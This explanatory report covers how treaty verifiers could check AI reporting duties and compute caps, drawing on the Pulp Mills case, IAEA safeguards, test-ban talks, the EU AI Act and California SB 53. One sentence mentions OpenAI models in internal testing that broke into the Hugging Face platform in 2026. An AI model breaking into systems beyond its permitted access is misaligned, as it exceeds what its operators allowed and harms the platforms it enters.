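# Verifying procedural and substantive obligations in AI treaties

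## What procedural duties and substantive limits are

A treaty on artificial intelligence can impose procedural obligations and substantive limits on states. A procedural obligation is a duty to take a step, whatever the result, such as reporting a training run (the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model), assessing a model's risks before release, or notifying other governments of a serious incident. A substantive limit restricts what anyone may do or build. It might forbid training runs above a certain size, or the deployment of any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Many proposals contain both. For example, states could agree to report every run above one size and to ban every run above a larger one.

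Verification means gathering and weighing evidence on whether parties comply with a treaty, as distinct from punishing a breach. The verifier may be another state, an international body or an auditor. Most checks start from a declaration, a formal statement of facts that the treaty requires from the state or company under examination, known as the declaring party. For a procedural obligation, the verifier asks whether the declaring party took the required step on time, and whether the information it gave was true (correctness) and left nothing out (completeness). For a substantive limit, the verifier has to establish a fact about the world that the declaring party may have reason to hide. Often this means establishing that something did not happen, such as a forbidden training run anywhere on a state's territory.

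### Conduct and result

International lawyers also use an older distinction, borrowed from French civil law, between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about an outcome, and a state that fails is in breach however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make an adequate effort, and a state that does so is not in breach even if the outcome is bad. For example, a haulier owes the customer delivery of the goods, while a doctor owes the patient competent treatment but cannot promise a cure.

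Whether an obligation is procedural or substantive is a separate question from whether it requires conduct or a result. For example, a duty to file a notice within fourteen days is procedural, but it is an obligation of result because good intentions do not excuse a missing notice. The substantive duty to take all reasonable measures against dangerous deployments by private companies is an obligation of conduct, which lawyers call due diligence.

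| | Obligation of result | Obligation of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural obligation** | Notify the treaty body within 14 days of starting a large training run | Negotiate in good faith before deploying a model to which another party objects |
| **Substantive limit** | Carry out no training run above the cap | Make serious efforts to stop companies from exceeding the cap |

Whether an obligation is one of result or of conduct matters to a verifier as much as whether it is procedural or substantive. An obligation of result requires proof of one fact, such as whether a party gave notice or whether a training run took place. An obligation of conduct requires both the facts and a standard for how much effort was enough, and the parties can dispute that standard even when they agree on the facts.

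### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (April 2010), the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled on both procedural and substantive obligations. The river forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, requires a state planning works that could affect the water to first inform a joint river commission. If the commission finds that the works might do significant harm, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify its neighbor through the commission, wait for a reply and, if the neighbor objects, negotiate. Other articles of the treaty require both states to protect the river from pollution and preserve its ecological balance.

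Uruguay licensed two pulp mills on its bank, near the town of Fray Bentos. It issued the first environmental authorization in October 2003, to the Spanish company ENCE, and the second in February 2005, to the Finnish company Botnia. ENCE gave up its site, but Botnia's mill began operating in November 2007, while the case Argentina brought in 2006 was still before the Court.

Argentina won on procedure by thirteen votes to one. Uruguay had not informed the commission before issuing the authorizations, although the commission had asked for the information several times. Argentina received the environmental impact assessments only after the authorizations, and not through the commission. Uruguay had also authorized construction before the negotiation period ended. The judges could make these findings from the treaty text and dated documents, such as the authorizations, the commission's requests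 and the letters between the governments, without samples from the river. Uruguay argued that the commission had learned of the plans by other routes, including from the companies. The Court answered that information from companies or other private sources could not replace the notice that the state owed. By the same reasoning, a developer's blog post about a new model would not fulfill its government's duty to notify under an AI treaty.

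Argentina lost its pollution claim by eleven votes to three. It had to prove either that the mill had made the river worse or that Uruguay had not supervised the mill adequately. Argentina argued that a precautionary approach should shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. The Court disagreed, though it expected Uruguay to cooperate in supplying evidence. Both sides filed large volumes of measurements and drew opposite conclusions from them. The Court examined each pollutant in turn, and phosphorus best shows how hard it was to prove that the mill was responsible. The river carried a lot of phosphorus, but farms and towns upstream also discharged it, and the Court judged the mill's share insignificant compared with the total. The Court also did not accept that Argentina had linked an algal bloom in February 2009 to the mill. It found no conclusive evidence that the mill had caused harm or that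 Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence.

Two of the dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, thought the Court had handled the science badly. They thought judges could not settle such questions by comparing the parties' own reports, and that the Court should have appointed independent experts. If they are right, part of Argentina's defeat reflects the Court's method of inquiry rather than the state of the river. Verifiers face the same problem, because a finding of "no breach proved" depends on who took the measurements.

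Argentina had also argued that the procedural breaches entailed substantive ones. The Court saw a link between the two sets of duties, since notice and consultation are meant to prevent harm, but held that breaches of each had to be proved separately. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the Court held that declaring the procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction, and the mill kept operating. The Court also applied the lawyers' older distinction, classing the substantive duty to adopt and enforce measures protecting the river's ecological balance as an obligation of conduct.

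The Court divided its findings in the same way in December 2015, when it ruled on Nicaragua's complaint about a road that Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River. It found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road's environmental impact before construction, but that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The road accounted for at most 2 percent of the river's sediment, and the Court would not infer such harm from that share.

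Procedural duties were easier to verify than substantive ones in these cases, but that is not a general rule. Argentina could prove that notice was missing because the project itself was visible. A pulp mill stands on a riverbank and needs a public permit. A training run happens inside a building that may hold a hundred other workloads, and a verifier who does not know about the run cannot know that a report on it is overdue. The substantive claim was hard to prove because the rule Argentina invoked required it to trace a harm to one source among many. A limit on an input, such as a maximum daily discharge from the mill's own pipe, could have been checked with a meter, without proving what caused the harm. Most proposals for substantive limits on AI are limits on an input, in this case computation.

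### Chips, data centers and FLOP

Developers train large AI models on specialized chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Analysts usually express the capacity of mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses thousands of such chips, along with their power supply, cooling and the fast network that lets them work on one task.

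The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measure the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measure its speed. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision, so a treaty has to specify the precision.

During training the chips pass text or other data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, a little at a time. The total work can be estimated in two independent ways. The first starts from the model. For each token (a word or piece of a word) every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the chips compute the correction, which gives

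training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 and modest by the standards of 2026, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The product is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The second estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × share of the peak achieved × time.

Meta used up to 16,000 H100s. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, a typical figure for large runs, together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and need about 69 days for a run of that size. At the same efficiency, a data center with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

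A compute cap is a maximum number of FLOP for a training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for regulating AI through computation. Large collections of chips are physical and draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice. For example, 16,000 H100s use more than 11 megawatts, excluding cooling. Governments can count chips and their output, and they can withhold chips, which they cannot do with ideas or published data. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. States already exploit these features. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

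Computation is still a proxy for what worries governments, which is what a model can do. More computation has generally meant more capable models, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about a third as much in a year, and a fixed cap would permit more and more capable systems. A limit on capability itself would avoid this problem, but the verifier would have to test models, agree with the declaring party on what counts as passing, and rule out that a model had performed below its ability. Proposals use FLOP largely because it is easier to check, even though it tracks the danger only loosely.

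A compute threshold can trigger a procedural obligation instead of a ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, but the threshold does not limit how large a model the developer may train. A verifier needs a trustworthy count of the computation to check either a reporting threshold or a cap.

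### What states have agreed so far

No agreement between states yet caps computation. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, have only held talks and promised warnings. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on September 24, 2026 that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations. By the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington two days later, both governments had confirmed a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their parallel statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The American text also uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred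 term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) later reported that Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it did not mention a session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. Bessent mentioned neither in his own account on returning, in the AsiaOne report. He did describe a new understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, which is a substantive limit but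 is so far known only from an interview.

The September commitments are all procedural, and they specify little. The two governments must hold an exchange and set up a channel, but the statements don't say whether a government that learns of an incident must use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a definition of an incident, one side could not tell whether a silent channel meant that nothing had happened or that the other side had kept quiet. In an opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri raised a different limitation, that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two countries' next discussions to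 cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, has produced a binding Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. To enter into force, it needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not met this requirement by the end of 2025. The convention covers AI used by public authorities and by private actors working for them. For other private companies, each party may either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other measures. The convention excludes activities that protect national security and most research on systems not yet in use.

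The convention's procedural obligations are more concrete than its substantive ones. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It must maintain measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, with documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. It must also have a body that oversees compliance. The substantive duties, such as keeping AI consistent with human rights and protecting democratic processes, are broad and set no figure that a verifier could measure against. The convention's only obligation on prohibitions is procedural. Each party must assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it can comply by carrying out the assessment and deciding to ban nothing.

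## Turning an obligation into claims that can be checked

A verifier first rewrites a treaty clause as factual claims, then asks who holds the evidence for each claim and what observation would contradict it. If no observation could contradict a claim, the parties need to redraft the clause.

Suppose a treaty requires each party to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP within 14 days of its start. This obligation contains at least four claims.

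| Claim | Who holds the evidence | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The party filed a report on run A | The treaty body, in its own registry | No report in the registry |
| The report arrived within 14 days of the start | The registry for the filing date, the developer and the data center for the start date | Job records or power readings that show an earlier start |
| The report on run A is true | The developer and the data center's operator | A repeat of part of the run that gives a different result |
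| The party carried out no other run above 10^26 FLOP | Everyone on its territory who controls enough chips | One unreported run |

The verifier holds all the evidence for only the first claim. For the other claims, it depends on people who may want to mislead it, and for the last claim, it may not know who those people are.

A vague clause, such as a duty to take "appropriate" measures against a risk, cannot be checked until someone specifies which measures count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) translate a range of policy goals into rules about models, data and code in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. For example, a duty to stop developing a dangerous model becomes a claim that no newer, more capable model descends from it. A duty to deploy a model safely can become a list of inputs the developer must filter out and checks it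 must run on outputs. They warn that a precise rule may still miss its purpose, and verification can only establish that a party kept the rule.

### One document or every chip

One document proves that a party filed a report, because the claim is only that something exists. The claim that no run exceeded a cap covers every chip on the party's territory, so finding many compliant runs does not prove it, although finding one forbidden run disproves it.

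Failing to find a report is usually weak evidence that none exists, because it may be somewhere else. A treaty can solve this by stating that a report counts only if it reaches a named registry. If the report is not there, the state has breached its obligation. Under the Statute of the River Uruguay, for example, only notice given through the joint commission counted.

Drafters can narrow the search for a forbidden training run by requiring parties to declare every data center above a certain size and making an undeclared one a breach in itself. A verifier that found an undeclared data center would not have to prove what its chips had computed.

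### Correctness and completeness

The distinction between correct and complete declarations comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, under which they declare all their nuclear material. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, describes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* how the agency came to check declarations for both correctness and completeness.

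For about 20 years, inspectors focused on declared material at declared facilities and assessed each facility separately. They looked for undeclared production inside those facilities, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. A state could therefore pass every inspection while building a weapons program at another site. The discovery of a secret program in Iraq, which had such an agreement, exposed this gap in 1991.

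The agency's member states responded in September 1991 by asking it to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's nuclear inventory. In February 1993 its board demanded the same for North Korea's first declaration, after inspectors had found an anomaly. Rockwood argues that the agency had always had the authority to do this. The negotiators who drafted the model agreement in 1970 and 1971 had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to the material a state reported. But the agreements gave inspectors few ways to search for anything else. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider and more routine access to information and places, but only in states that accept it. Some governments later denied that the agency could look for undeclared activities without the protocol. An AI treaty could avoid that dispute by stating both the right to check completeness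 and the access that goes with it.

Critics of completeness checks also objected that nobody can prove a negative. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, conceded that no system could give absolute assurance. Rockwood replies that inspectors can look for the traces a hidden program would leave. In Iraq before the 2003 war, they found none and concluded with high confidence, and correctly, that Iraq had not resumed its weapons program. The strength of such a conclusion depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would have found a violation if there had been one. This probability is low when inspectors search only convenient places, which Blix compared to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. An AI verifier that visited only declared data centers would likewise have little chance of detecting violations at undeclared ones.

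### Four claims about computation

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's two questions and arrived at four claims. If all four are true, a party has kept the rules on large-scale AI, by which they mean work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

- **Declared runs are accurate.** The declaring party did the training that it describes, with the data and code that it describes, and got the model that it presents. The same applies to other declared uses of the chips.
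- **Declared models have the required properties.** An honest declaration can describe a breach. For instance, a company may openly list training data that includes prohibited biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices.
- **Known data centers have no undeclared uses.** The declared work accounts for what the chips could have done.
- **There are no undeclared data centers.** This includes large collections of chips that one party controls but has spread over many sites.

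The list covers every large violation, because any large use of chips is either declared or undeclared. The checks on accuracy and properties cover declared use. Undeclared use must take place in a data center that the verifier either knows about or doesn't.

A party that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. Suppose the detection probabilities for violations of the four claims are 95, 90, 80 and 20 percent. The whole system then detects a well-planned violation about 20 percent of the time, and raising the 95 to 99 would not change that. Baker and colleagues add that a party could split a violation across routes, keeping each part below the size a verifier looks for. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, it could exceed the limit by doing 6 × 10^25 in a known data center and the same in a hidden one. They suggest halving the size that triggers concern on each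 route, since a violation split between two routes must put at least half on one of them.

Some obligations do not need all four checks.

| Obligation | Declared runs accurate | Required properties | No undeclared uses | No undeclared data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give another party access to the model promised, not a cheaper one | Yes | No | No | No |
| Own no more than a fixed amount of computing capacity | No | No | No | Yes |
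| Report every training run above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out no training run above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The duty to report training runs is procedural and the ban on runs above the cap is substantive, but verifying them takes almost the same checks. Every report in the registry could be accurate while the year's largest run is missing, and the verifier could discover the omission only by searching known data centers and looking for unknown ones. The only extra check for the ban is to compare each run's declared size with the cap, which is easy once the verifier trusts the declaration.

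*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley calls advance warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, because both countries could continue to develop their models. Such an agreement may be easier to sign than a cap, but it leaves the verifier with as much to search. It also gives the parties less reason to cheat, since a government that may lawfully carry out a run gains only secrecy by hiding it.

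### Sampling and detection probability

A verifier rarely has time to check everything on a list, so it checks a random sample. Suppose a share f of the items is false and the verifier draws k of them. Each draw has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true item, so the chance that all k are true is (1 − f)^k. The chance of drawing at least one false item is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 percent of the items on a list are false and the verifier draws 300 at random, the chance of drawing at least one false item is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The length of the list hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample, so 300 draws work about as well on a million items as on ten thousand. But if the share of false items falls to 0.1 percent, the verifier needs about 3,000 draws for the same chance.

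For example, a data center with 100,000 H100s needs 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is 8 percent of its work in a year. If the operator disguises that run as ordinary customer jobs in its records, a verifier that checks random blocks of the year's work needs to check about 37 to have a 95 percent chance of hitting a false one. A disguised run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth of the time, so the verifier needs to check about 375.

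Drawing a false item helps only if the verifier can tell that it is false. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) therefore combines the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of recognizing it in its definition of detection probability. If a verifier recognizes only half of the false items it draws, f in the formula falls by half, and the chance of detection with 300 draws falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. For training runs, recognizing a false item depends on re-execution, which means repeating part of the declared computation.

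The declaring party must also commit to its list before it learns which items the verifier has drawn. Otherwise, it could correct those items and leave the rest false. Sampling is poor at finding a single serious violation. If one of 200 reports is false and the verifier checks 60, it has a 30 percent chance of finding the false one, and it must check all 200 to be sure of drawing it. Most importantly, the verifier can sample only from the declared list, so it will never draw an undeclared data center, however many items it checks. The formula therefore applies only to checking a declaration's correctness, and checking its completeness requires a different kind of search.

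### False alarms

A check can also flag a party that has complied. Suppose a verifier carries out 1,000 checks, and 10 of them concern real violations. If the checks detect 90 percent of violations and wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant cases, they will flag 9 violations and about 50 compliant cases. Only about 15 percent of those 59 alarms are real.

Such a check is still useful. Only one of the 941 cases without an alarm is a violation, so a clean result lowers the chance of a violation from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. But an alarm alone is a poor reason to accuse a government. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability in its material accounting low, for example at 1 percent. In the example above, that would reduce the false alarms to about 10, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

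A second check on the flagged cases helps more. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 8 real violations and 2 or 3 false alarms remain, so more than three quarters of the alarms are real. However, the verifier now misses 2 of the 10 violations instead of 1. If both checks rely on the same faulty meter, the second adds little. Baker and colleagues propose a sequence of this kind for ambiguous findings, in which the verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and in extreme cases demand that the chips be switched off while it finds out more.

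The result also depends on the assumption that 1 percent of the checks concern real violations, a share no verifier will know in advance. If the share were 10 percent, the same instrument would produce 90 real alarms and 45 false ones. Two governments that disagree about how common violations are can therefore draw different conclusions from the same alarm without either making an error.

### The dispute over test-ban inspections

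Governments have no formula for deciding how high the detection probability has to be. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

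American records largely support this, although seismology did inform the discussion. At a White House meeting on February 18, 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected about 60 suspicious events a year. He thought six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*. Twelve days earlier, William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, had said that official policy was ten inspections and that six would be acceptable. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* also records his view that a single small test might escape detection but a militarily useful series would not.

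The number of inspections, which the two sides disputed, affects the chance of reaching the site of a secret test. Suppose that the 60 events include one secret test and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 5 percent chance of reaching the right site, and seven have a 12 percent chance. If the events include six tests, three inspections have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, and seven have a 54 percent chance. Foster expected intelligence to eliminate as many as half of the unidentified events. With 30 events left, including all six tests, the chances rise to 50 percent for three inspections and 83 percent for seven. Halving the number of events would thus help about as much as adding four inspections. Real inspectors would have improved their odds by going to the most suspicious sites, but they might also have reached the right site and found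 nothing. The calculation also doesn't establish whether a 28 percent chance is enough to deter a government from cheating or an 83 percent chance enough to trust it.

The two governments did not calculate their numbers. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that the figure was eight to ten. No interpreter had been in the room. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963) shows that the American delegate in Geneva described seven as a step toward the Soviet position and a token of interest in a treaty.

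The delegate also quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who had said the talks still lacked an answer to the question "the number of what?" The United States then defined an inspection as a search of up to 500 square kilometers by a team that included 14 experts from the other nuclear side. An AI treaty that allowed ten inspections a year would likewise need to specify how many buildings, chips and records each inspection covered.

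Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying, and in July 1963 he withdrew his offer to allow even three. The treaty that followed banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The 1963 talks are only one case. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, using features such as how much access inspectors had and whether a party could refuse an inspection. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. The treaty banning biological weapons scored 19, while START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 59. The paper attributes the exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. The ranking is rough, because the scores come from a two-day research event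 and depend on weights the researchers chose. But the weights alone can't explain the gap between those two treaties, since the biological weapons treaty has no negotiated verification protocol.

### How large a violation, and how soon

A detection probability means little until the parties say how large a violation they want to detect and how quickly. Nuclear safeguards define both, as a "significant quantity" and a "detection time". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The detection time is the time available to catch a diversion, which depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The agency estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and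 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

These numbers are open to dispute. According to Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, because a skilled designer needs far less material. He also points out that the agency aimed to detect a diversion of unused plutonium within a month, although by its own estimate a state could make bomb parts from plutonium metal in 10 days, so inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive weeks too late.

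An AI treaty needs the same two numbers, but they would be less stable. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, whereas the computation needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They think verification should focus on whichever models are most capable at the time, so that governments understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

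Verifiers also have little time to catch a violation. A verifier that checks once a year could discover a 29-day training run eleven months after it ended. In a data center ten times as large, the same run would take about three days. Late discovery is a problem because the owner can copy a finished model, whereas inspectors may still be able to recover diverted plutonium. More frequent checks would help, but Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the frequency.

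The parties must also decide how to add up small amounts. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from a protracted one, in which it removes a little at a time. A developer could likewise train a model for two weeks, pause for three months and resume. Unless the treaty counts all the computation that went into the model, each part could stay below the threshold, and the developer would have nothing to report.

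## Checking that a required report was filed and is true

Verifiers check required reports in five steps. They list who must file, check each report's date and contents, test whether its figures agree with each other, compare them with records that other people hold, and audit a sample. The first step is difficult for a regulator that relies on a computing threshold, because it usually learns from the report itself that a model has crossed the threshold. A tax office can use its register of companies to find those that have not filed, but this regulator has no such register.

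### Who owes a report

Two laws already impose reporting duties above a computing threshold. Both bind companies rather than states, but a treaty body would face the same problems. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. *California SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year counts as large and has more duties.

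| Duty | Who owes it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Provider | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it |
| SB 53 transparency report on a model | Frontier developer | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| SB 53 framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developer | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days |
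| SB 53 summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Large frontier developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets |
| SB 53 report of a critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

An outsider can often check the revenue test against audited accounts, but the computing test is harder to check. If the Commission has no notice for a model, the model may be below the threshold or its provider may be in breach, and the registry doesn't show which. California's transparency reports don't settle the matter, because they must give the release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the training computation. California's legislature anticipated the problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every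 year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still counts the choice of which companies to cover among California's open design questions. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's.

A regulator can also ask companies directly. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, including the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published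 the full list (Zhang Ying, 2026, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*). If a provider has failed to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider, but these requests and powers help only with companies that the AI Office already knows about.

Another gap is that the AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang argues that it is therefore unclear whether the duties apply to models still in internal testing, such as the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) narrow this gap. A notice can be due before training ends, and a model counts as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes essential to a product it sells. But a developer could still keep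 its strongest model for research and have no duties to the Commission. SB 53 covers developers from the start of training and requires large developers to report on internal use, though the transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to third parties.

A treaty could avoid much of this ambiguity by requiring a report from every company that controls more than a set number of chips, even if the company trained nothing above the threshold. Failing to file would then be a breach. A company that wanted to hide a training run above the threshold would have to lie, whereas under present laws it can stay silent. The verifier would still need a list of companies that hold chips, but that is easier to compile than a list of training runs.

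### Which computation counts

Suppose the verifier knows the company and the model. Whether a report is due then depends on how the law counts, and there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. Both laws count more than that. Three activities cause most of the difficulty:

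- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of data.
- **Distillation** is training a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher".
- **Generated data** is text or other material that a model produces for use in training.

For example, suppose a developer trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with 500 billion parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens, and the developer included the best 1 trillion in the student's training data. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher used 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the teacher had taken 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

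| What the rule counts | Total for the student | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the writing of the text that the developer kept | 7 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the writing of the text that it discarded | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also the teacher's training | 5.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The European Commission counts discarded text but not the teacher's training, so this developer must notify. If the generated text were publicly accessible, the guidelines would exclude the compute used to generate it, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The total would then fall to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would not have to notify. SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, but does not mention generated data or teachers. If every number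 in the example were ten times larger, the student's total would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a narrow reading of SB 53 and 1.1 × 10^26 on a broad one, and the California law would apply only on the broad reading.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include the teacher model in the total. They want developers to count everything spent on a model, including abandoned versions, and to exempt only open resources that others made and work that purely reduces risks to society. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, its teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing a model this way can cut the training computation needed by a factor of up to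 ten, and propose that regulators take the saving into account. A total that leaves out the teacher is easier to check, since another company may have trained the teacher years earlier, but it is a worse guide to what the student can do.

In the EU, how fine-tuning computation is counted depends on who does the fine-tuning. Any computation the original provider adds after release counts toward the same model's total. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that adds 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify, but one that adds 1.1 × 10^25 does. If the modifying company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model already classed as posing systemic risk is a third of 10^25, and 9 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to trigger the duty. A verifier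 therefore has to find out how much computation the modifying company used and whether it could have known or estimated the original figure.

Under SB 53, a model's total computation includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to computation that the person "has used, or intends to use". So a company that adds a little training to someone else's very large model would have a frontier model but apparently would not be a frontier developer.

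Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a different rule for a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. They would have counted fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15 percent of the original computation, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 percent from roughly that point. They say they drew such estimates from experiments designed for other purposes. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would stay below a threshold of 10^26 under their rule but exceeds it under SB 53.

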